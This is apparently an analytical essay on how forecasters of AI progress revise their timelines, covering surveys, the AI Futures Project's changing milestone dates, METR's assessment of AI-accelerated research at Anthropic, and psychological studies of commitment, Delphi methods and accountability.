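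If social pressure explains the gap between experts' own estimates and those they attribute to their colleagues, the pressure could sustain itself. An AI expert who privately says 50% and believes that her colleagues say 32% might lower her public estimate to 40% out of modesty. Her colleagues would then see one more cautious forecast and lower theirs. But the same gap may not exist for AGI timelines, because a question about machine consciousness is more speculative, and possibly more embarrassing to answer, than one about when AI will be able to do office work. Researchers could check by asking experts to guess their colleagues' median AGI date and by comparing anonymous answers with public ones.

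### One chart, one median, a few famous names

AI forecasters share many inputs, such as METR's measurements of the time horizon. Suppose ten forecasters expect a milestone after eight more doublings of the time horizon, and all take the doubling time from the same chart. If the chart shows a doubling time of four months, they will expect the milestone in 32 months. If the true doubling time is six months, the milestone will take 48 months, and all ten forecasts will be 16 months too early. The forecasters' agreement would add no evidence beyond what is already in the chart.

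Forecasters can use the same data and still reach different forecasts. Ramez Naam, for example, argued for slower progress partly by disputing what benchmark trends imply for real work. Researchers would need scores on many separate questions to measure how correlated forecasters' errors are, just as they would to measure bias. Agreement on a single date is very weak evidence of correlated errors, because forecasters would also agree if they were all correct.

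Some forecasters report using each other's numbers. When Caviola and Saad asked participants for their reasoning, some mentioned other experts' AI timelines, and one cited an earlier survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues. Another took a lower bound of 0.1% for digital minds by 2030 from a 2023 paper by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. Sebo and Long had chosen a very low figure to be generous to sceptics, and wrote that the real chance was much higher. It was reasonable to use this figure as a lower bound, but a reader who does not know its source may count the same opinion twice. The participants' comments do not show how much these sources changed their forecasts.

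Platforms that display a median make copying easier, and the choice of statistic affects how forecasters revise. If five forecasters say 2029, 2031, 2033, 2040 and 2082, their median is 2033 and their mean is 2043. Showing them the mean would move most of their forecasts later, while showing them the median would mainly move the two late forecasts earlier. In Zurich, the inflated mean helped because most people had guessed too low. For AGI, nobody knows which statistic would help. A platform could measure how much displaying the median changes forecasts by hiding it from a randomly chosen half of its forecasters.

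Prominent forecasters may be AI's closest equivalent to the central person in Becker and colleagues' experiment. When Eli Lifland revised his median after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the change could influence people who had read neither METR's report nor his model. Mowshowitz's account of that episode gives the order in which people revised their views, but it doesn't establish whether some deferred to others or all reacted to the same report.

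The comparison with the experiment is also imperfect because the researchers chose the central person at random, whereas people usually follow Lifland or METR because they seem to know more. Following them should therefore work better than following someone chosen at random, but fame was a poor guide to accuracy among Tetlock's experts. AI forecasters who revise little are not necessarily more accurate either. A forecaster with one big theory and a large audience may revise less than anyone else, and would then pull the group's average towards her own date whether or not it is right.

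### Why ignoring others is also a mistake

Forecasters who ignore other people's forecasts usually make larger errors, although they avoid copying other people's mistakes. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. So unless all the members agree, the group's average has a smaller squared error than its members have on average. It may still be badly wrong, and some members will often do better, but few can know in advance that they will.

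Averaging forecasts helps with dates too. Becker describes a 1944 survey that asked soldiers when the Second World War would reach an armistice. Their mean forecast was more accurate than 85% of the individual ones. People also benefit from seeing a few others' answers without any formal averaging. In one estimation game in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people played in groups of six and saw each other's estimates. The median individual error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of this, and then to 9.8.

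Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts but seldom remove it. If a hundred forecasters are each typically off by ten years and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average is typically off by about 5.5 years. That is much worse than the one year it would be if their errors were independent, but a forecaster who keeps her own date instead of using the average is typically off by nearly twice as much.

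People seem to give other people's answers too little weight. From the 2017 experiment, Becker estimates that a participant whose first answer was exactly right gave it about 74% of the weight when she revised, and gave the rest to the average of her contacts' answers. Less accurate participants gave their own answers somewhat less weight. In the equal groups, each person had about four contacts, so someone with no reason to think she was more accurate than they were should have given her own answer about 20%. Accurate participants did well to stay close to their first answers, but they could not be sure that those answers were accurate.

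How far an AI forecaster should revise her date toward other people's depends on where their forecasts came from. Agreement among ten colleagues should move her a lot if they worked independently, using data on chips, benchmarks and hiring, but only slightly if they all took their dates from one report that she has already read. If she then publishes only her revised date, the group loses information. Suppose her own evidence points to 2030, the visible median is 2040, and she settles on 2037. Unless she publishes both her dates, the next reader will see another forecast close to the consensus and will not learn that someone had evidence for 2030.

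## How forecasters have revised their AI timelines

When a forecaster publishes each revision with its date, other people can check how she handles evidence, years before anyone knows whether she was right. They can look at whether her revisions were predictable. They should not be, because if she gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to give it 40% next month, she already has a reason to say 40%.

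A forecast need not be equally likely to rise or fall. A forecaster might give AI a 30% chance of passing some test this year, with a new model due next week. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the model will be impressive, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 75% chance that it won't be, which would lower her forecast to 20%. Her forecast will probably fall, but the probability-weighted average of her possible forecasts next week is still 30% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%).

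Steady drift in a forecast is a warning sign. If someone's date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2047, 2044 and 2041 in successive years, anyone could guess the next revision, so the forecaster should probably have moved further the first time. Drift towards later dates is easier to justify, since someone waiting for a breakthrough with a small, constant chance each year should keep moving their median later until it happens. Justifying steady drift towards earlier dates would require the opposite situation, such as a run of small advances that a rare setback could have ended.

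### Comparing movement with certainty

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure how far someone's probabilities move by adding up the squares of the changes. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the probability *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. If *p*′ is the next probability, and its average equals *p* as it should, then

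E[(*p*′ − *p*)²] = E[*p*′²] − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p*′(1 − *p*′)].

On average, a rational forecaster's beliefs move as much as her uncertainty falls. If they move much more than that, she is probably reacting to noise. If she becomes very certain though her beliefs have hardly moved, she may be ignoring evidence against what she already thought.

A hypothetical forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030, then changes this to 15%, 25% and finally 60%. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.35² = 0.195. Her uncertainty, the probability she gives the milestone times the probability she gives against it, is 0.24 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen.

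This series alone can't establish overreaction, though it looks like it, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average. Even a perfect forecaster will sometimes see evidence point one way and then the other. A rational forecaster who starts at 40% should expect a total movement of 0.24 by the time the question resolves, but if a single announcement settles it, the total will be 0.36 for a "yes" and 0.16 for a "no". Because movement can't be negative, she has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching ten times the expected total, or 2.4, and 0.195 is far below that. Showing that the forecaster in this example overreacts would require many series of forecasts, on questions that do not all depend on the same news.

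Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to people who forecast world events in a tournament, and found that their forecasts moved more than their gains in certainty justified. The test is hard to apply to AI timelines because it requires a series of probabilities for the same event, and forecasters often publish only a median year.

### Slow revisions and the excuses for them

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), William Nordhaus found that when forecasters repeatedly revised a forecast of the same quantity, such as growth in a particular year, successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. He thought that forecasters take too long to accept a surprise. Institutions may also prefer several small revisions to one large, embarrassing one. But a group's average can keep moving in one direction even when no member is slow to update, because members notice the news at different times. A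 steady shift in a survey median is therefore weaker evidence of slow updating than a steady shift in one person's forecasts.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared styles of revision in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), using more than 400,000 forecasts from the IARPA tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. Copying the first habit would not necessarily make anyone more accurate, though. The forecasters who made small changes had an advantage because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, and major news sometimes justifies a large change.

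Tetlock studied what experts do when events favour a rival's theory. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how likely it was if their own view was right, and how likely if the main rival view was. Their answers determine how far they should revise afterwards. For example, an expert who is 80% sure of her view might give an event a 30% chance if she is right and a 90% chance if her rival is. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to 57% (from odds of 4:1 to 4:3). In *Expert Political Judgment*, experts who had been wrong typically revised their views much less than their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs revised theirs less than foxes.

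The experts gave many reasons for not changing their views. Some said the conditions they had assumed never held, because a government had not followed the expected policy. Others blamed an unforeseeable outside shock, or insisted that the predicted event had almost happened or would still happen later. Any of these explanations can be true, but experts seldom said that their correct forecasts had nearly been wrong, so they judged their failures more leniently than their successes.

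People on both sides of the argument over AI can defend a failed forecast. Someone whose predicted date for AGI has passed can say they were wrong only about the timing. Someone who thought AI would never solve research mathematics can say that the problems it solved were unusually suited to computers.

### LEAP's repeated question

In a rare repeat survey of the same people, LEAP asked panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute used these probabilities to calculate the level they expected on average.

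| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times, about nine months apart. In that period, AI passed benchmark levels that many panelists had not expected until the end of 2026 or later. This early progress did not necessarily call for larger shifts in their forecasts. Someone who already expected AI to be capable by 2040 had little reason to change her answer, and AI's effect on society also depends on how widely people use it.

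The averages also hide many changes in individual answers. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. News from those nine months seems unlikely to explain why 11% came to expect far less of AI. Many of them may have forgotten their first answer and read a vague scale differently the second time. The institute could measure this noise by asking the question twice within a week.

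Superforecasters moved nearly twice as far as experts and closed about half of the gap between the two groups. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome shifted from a technology of the decade in 2025, chosen by 38%, to a technology of the century by spring 2026, chosen by 43%. They may have been slow to revise their views in 2025, or they may have learned from the experts' answers, which LEAP publishes. Two rounds are too few to show drift, but similar rises in the average in the third and fourth rounds would start to suggest that panelists are spreading one large revision over several rounds.

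### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the reasons for its revisions, which makes them easier to follow than most forecasters' revisions. *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, described AI that codes better than any human in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025 they released a new model with later dates. They attributed most of the change to the modelling, mainly a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, rather than to disappointing news.

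Their later updates use three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a similar standard for research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives the published medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead for the first two milestones.

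| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

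Anyone who compares Kokotajlo's 2029 with his 2027 will understate how far he moved, because the later forecast is for a more demanding milestone.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives several reasons for the earlier dates. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's time horizon, and the team shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which at four months each would bring a simple extrapolation forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. A good part of his revision therefore came from his impression of one model rather than from a measurement. The team also gave a little weight to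 company researchers who repeatedly said that automated AI research was close.

By August the team wanted to rely less on the time horizon, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one of which uses company revenue. The one they preferred starts from how much AI speeds up programmers now, a factor *U*. It assumes that the excess over normal speed, *U* − 1, doubles every *D* months until the factor reaches the level *A* of an Automated Coder. The wait in months is then

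*D* · log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated *U* = 2, *D* = 5 and *A* = 20, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time (*D*) of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, and with that value the formula gives November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought the doubling time was longer than the surveys implied. Deferring to them made the calculated date six months later, but his overall median, which also drew on other evidence, was still November 2027.

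Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. Kokotajlo replied that exaggeration distorts the size of the reported gain more than its trend. If people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain will still double at the right rate. The argument fails if staff exaggerate more as the models improve.

The team said in August that its timelines had barely changed, and was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates. But each method sets only one input to the same model, the amount of computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) needed to automate coding. An error elsewhere in the model would affect all three dates.

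The team has also graded *AI 2027* against events. In April it judged that things were happening about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70–90% as fast. In November it concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The November result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones and does not show that events overtook the scenario, because it concerns a single quantity, while they covered the pace of events more generally. The team was also grading its own scenario, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data had found slower growth than *AI 2027* projected.

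### The November assessment of Anthropic

The team's November revision relied mainly on METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which included about 15 interviews with key employees. METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, which Anthropic heavily redacted before publication.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would mean about two years of earlier progress in one year. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the estimate varies even more across the analyses METR tried than the interval suggests. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every analysis came out at around two. These reports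 can both be true if a few analyses produced very different estimates.

METR writes that "most" of the staff who worked on the project came to think that progress had roughly doubled, but acknowledges that staff still disagree. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

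Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, inferred a smaller speedup from the public scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argued that after allowing for that jump, the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the public part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion. His reply is correct, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR, because outsiders can't examine the other reasons.

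Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. But Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They took METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which fits 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In Kokotajlo's August version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

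An outcome that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model. A forecaster might have been 90% confident in the model, and have given such a fast pace a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Her confidence in the model should then fall to about 55% (from odds of 9:1 to 1.2:1). But this assumes that the acceleration happened. On Ord's reading, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 times, if AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected an effect of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, so on that reading he would have been only slightly wrong. He instead accepts METR's reading and says he was seriously wrong.

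The team calculated a new date using only the simulated futures in which AI had the effect that METR's report implied, and got a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the most fragile because it comes from a small, extreme part of a model that had just failed. In a typical simulation that the team kept, AI was already as good as a median human researcher at choosing which experiments to run by September 2026. Anthropic's staff, however, told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and made few contributions entirely on its own.

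### Should they have revised sooner?

Mowshowitz complains that people should have made these revisions months earlier, which amounts to saying that their November forecasts were predictable. If public evidence in October already implied a twofold pace, anyone could have foreseen which way forecasts would move once METR confirmed it.

In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that the total output of Anthropic's researchers had still probably more than doubled, if the code was as good as before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic published an estimate in September that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. An estimate of 1.7 times followed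 before METR's report came out.

But these signs were harder to interpret at the time than they are now. Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him, and even a reader who fully accepted his figure in July could have expected a much smaller overall effect. Doubling each researcher's output does not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland and his co-authors stress the same distinction, which is why they found METR's estimate so striking.

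The test scores were ambiguous too. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on where the new trend began. Its next model, Opus 4.7, scored close to the old trend. Epoch AI had shown a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, but linked it to the reasoning models of 2024, so this finding did not establish that another acceleration had begun in late 2025. The revenue data were also mixed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total.

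People also had good reasons to discount what companies said about themselves. When a forum user called wunan pointed out Anthropic's report that its heaviest users of AI felt twice as productive, one commenter rejected the claim, citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its staff survey was too small and too badly framed to be much evidence about the level of risk. METR also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself. METR's staff had therefore considered roughly the result they later found, although they did not expect it.

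Anthropic also described its pace less plainly than Mowshowitz implies. In its August risk report, it said publicly that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

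Mowshowitz's charge is fairer for October than for August. When the AI Futures Project published its forecasts on 16 August, Anthropic had not yet released the estimates of 1.5 and 1.7. Both were public by late October, and a careful forecaster should have made part of the revision before METR published its report. Lifland and his colleagues may have done so privately, since they published nothing between the two updates and say METR's report was the biggest of many reasons for their revision.

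Mowshowitz also worries that some people now make the opposite mistake, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when he sees it as only a serious possibility. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. A forecaster can reach a similar figure by keeping some doubt about METR's conclusion. If she is 60% confident that the conclusion is right, and gives the milestone a 60% chance in 2027 if it is right and 15% if it is wrong, her overall estimate is 42%.

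The AI Futures Project wrote in its post that it wanted to publish quickly because the matter was urgent, and that there might be errors in the modelling, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The team could not settle on why its model had been wrong, so it is hard to know whether the model underestimated a lasting trend or a temporary burst of progress. If the next update moves the dates to later years, the team may have overcorrected in November.

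The team's record since December 2025 could support either criticism. Its last three revisions all moved in the same direction, as Nordhaus would expect of forecasters who update too slowly. But if each revision were equally likely to move the dates earlier or later, all three would go the same way one time in four. Over a longer period, the dates moved later during 2025 and then back to about where they began, which resembles the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin test for. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the forecasts come from one small team answering closely related questions.

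Newer evidence mostly supports METR. Rodriguez reports that, according to Anthropic's latest share-offering filing, the company has crossed its own threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The filing takes into account both the current pace and the company's expectations for its next models. This confirms that Anthropic shares METR's view, but it is not independent evidence, because METR used the company's data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines publicly available models. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

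People will be able to check the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 sooner than most AI timelines. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported Amodei's call for one. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the team could say that this condition was not met, one of the defences Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed. The team might well be right, but the defence would be more convincing if they said now how large a slowdown would count.

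## Group practices tested for helping people change their minds

Forecasters who say in advance what evidence would count against their forecasts still have to judge those forecasts later, when they have been published under their own names. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s why people find it hard to give up a view they have stated, and have tested many ways to make it easier. Most participants were students, people playing managers of imaginary companies, or volunteers forecasting world events. None of the trials described here asked anyone to reconsider a published AI timeline, so applying their results to AI forecasters involves some guesswork.

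### Why commitment hardens a view

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but in 24 of the 36 rounds, three other people appeared to give the same wrong answer. In one version, these people were actors. In an anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, and the experimenters controlled the lights that showed the others' supposed answers. Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw the others'. The table gives results from the anonymous version.

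| What students did with their first answer | Average errors matching the group's, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Did not write it down | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on a pad and erased it after each round | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, perhaps because students suspected somebody might see it. Even the erased note helped, and Deutsch and Gerard think this was because it stopped students from misremembering what they had first thought.

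Commitment helped here because the group was wrong whenever it contradicted what students could plainly see. The experiment did not test whether students who had committed to a wrong answer would also have resisted a group that was right, but they probably would have. A forecaster who publishes a predicted date may therefore be less swayed by fashionable opinion but also less open to good arguments.

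In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play investing a company's money in one of two product lines. Some chose the product line themselves, and others were told that somebody else had chosen it. After seeing five years of results, the students decided how much more to invest. They invested the most when their own choice had failed. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means continuing a course of action, or investing more in it, despite evidence that it is failing.

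Later research on this finding has had mixed results. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment to a project more after spending time or money on it, and Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, called the effect of involvement in the first decision robust. But Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers in the Economics and Business Review (2021) and did not find the effect. Participants put more money into whichever product line was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this failed replication and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

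Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and his co-authors dropped this step because they thought it would improve participants' memory and so confuse the result. But Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests that writing a justification could itself commit people to their choice. Forecasters usually publish their reasons along with their dates, so the failed replication may apply less to them than to investors who never had to explain their choices.

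Researchers also disagree about why people escalate. Staw proposed that they want to justify themselves. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that people who chose a project like it better. People who had no say in the choice invest less on average because many of them would have picked the other option. If so, replacing a forecaster with someone who shares her opinion would achieve nothing. People also don't seem to escalate because they avoid bad news. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) found no bias in the information that decision makers looked for, so sending a committed forecaster more reports is unlikely to be enough to change her mind.

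Other people may also reward stubbornness. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident when those people stuck with something they had already invested in. The preference reversed when there was no earlier investment. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people who stick with an earlier investment are also trusted more. An AI forecaster who moves her forecast by ten years may be right to worry about how others will judge her.

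### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, makes it socially easier for experts to change their minds by keeping their answers anonymous. A facilitator sends the experts a question and each replies privately. The facilitator then returns a summary, usually the median and the range and sometimes the experts' reasons, and everyone privately answers again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the median of the last round becomes the group's forecast.

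Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials of Delphi in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary group meetings, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Most of these trials used students and asked questions whose answers were already known or soon would be.

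In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, participants who saw other people's reasons changed their forecasts less than those who saw only the group's median, but their changes were more often improvements. A group that chose between the two methods by how much people changed their forecasts would have picked the worse one.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Each person first researches the question and privately gives a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group discusses what the question means, what the evidence is and why the answers differ. The group doesn't have to reach agreement. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

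Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA on world events in IARPA's forecasting tournament and found that second estimates were generally more accurate than first ones. Because they compared the same people before and after discussion, some of the gain could have come from extra time to think. A stricter trial would ask a random half of the groups to estimate twice without talking.

Tests of both methods measured accuracy, which matters most, but the participants had nothing to retract. The methods might still suit people who do. A private second estimate lets a forecaster realize she has changed her mind before she has to tell anyone. Privacy alone doesn't fully prevent conformity, since students in Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous version who wrote nothing down still copied an average of 5.92 errors, compared with 7.08 face to face.

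### Training, teams and elite groups

The best evidence on practices for improving forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Mellers that won the IARPA tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested training, teamwork and "tracking", which meant putting the top 2% of forecasters together. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Team members shared information and discussed the reasons for their forecasts.

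*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. These gains are modest. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happened would have scored 10% better by saying 71.5%.

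The effect of tracking is harder to measure because the researchers could not assign people to the top group at random. Its members were already skilled, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that their scores did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years. Working with other excellent forecasters probably helped too, but they also gained a flattering title and a reason to work harder.

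Being on a team can also lead people to copy each other's mistakes. When Deutsch and Gerard told students who were judging lines anonymously that they belonged to a group, and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the students copied 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as students who were not in a group. The prize was for accuracy, but seven of the 15 students said they had felt an obligation to the others. The tournament's teams were accurate anyway, perhaps because members could look up facts and argue about them, which the students judging lines could not do.

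All these trials scored forecasts on new questions, most of which closed within a year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the participants and 199 events, reports that open-mindedness, political knowledge, training and teamwork predicted accuracy. No participant's career depended on questions such as whether a long-range missile test would happen by June, so the gains may be smaller or larger among people defending a position they are known for.

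### Answering for results or for reasoning

Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people invested less in a failing course of action when they expected to be judged on how they had made the decision, and more when they expected to be judged on its outcome. This finding became common management advice. But when other psychologists closely repeated the experiment, they found no effect from either kind of accountability. They found none in a second attempt either, with more participants and a stronger version of the treatment.

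A much larger trial measured accuracy instead. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues enrolled 1,850 people in the tournament's fourth year, trained them for 90 minutes and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. Over ten months, participants answered up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory. The outcome group was scored only on accuracy. The process group received a monthly grade for how they worked. Half the grade was based on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and process.

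| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings that led the reader to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice what they would be on the scale used for earlier examples. The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the year. Among individuals, the differences were much smaller, and the hybrid group did as well as the outcome group.

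Unlike the other columns, the last one measures whether people changed their minds. Forecasters from outside the experiment read participants' reasons, but not their probabilities, and could then revise their own forecasts. Reasons written by people in the process and hybrid groups changed more minds. When readers revised their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, whichever group the writer was in. Making forecasters answer for their reasoning therefore seems to help their readers more than it helps the forecasters themselves.

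Chang and colleagues also report that accountable forecasters did far better than unaccountable ones, scoring 0.282 against 0.411 (lower is better). This comparison is weaker because the paper is inconsistent about whether people were randomly assigned to the unaccountable group, and because that group also had no training. The lack of training may not matter much, since trained and untrained outcome groups scored almost the same (0.277 and 0.269). That is surprising given the earlier success of training, but these scores are for group averages, and averaging may already remove many of the errors that training corrects.

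Nobody can yet hold forecasters accountable for how their AGI forecasts turn out. An institute could score its staff on AI questions that close within a year or two, the kind of time frame for which Chang and colleagues think their results are most relevant. For later dates, it could ask staff to write out their reasoning for others to rate.

### Arguing against one's own view

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong opinions on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students usually find the study they agree with more convincing and end up surer of their opinion. The researchers largely removed this bias by telling students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Asking students to be fair and unbiased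 did not help.

This practice is close to what a committed AI forecaster needs, because it addresses how people evaluate new evidence. A forecaster who dismisses a high benchmark score because the test questions were too tidy can ask whether she would have raised the same objection to a low score. The students' ratings became more even-handed, but nobody could check whether they became more accurate, because the death penalty question has no agreed answer.

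Asking people for two good objections is probably safer than asking for ten, because asking for too many can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it difficult and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

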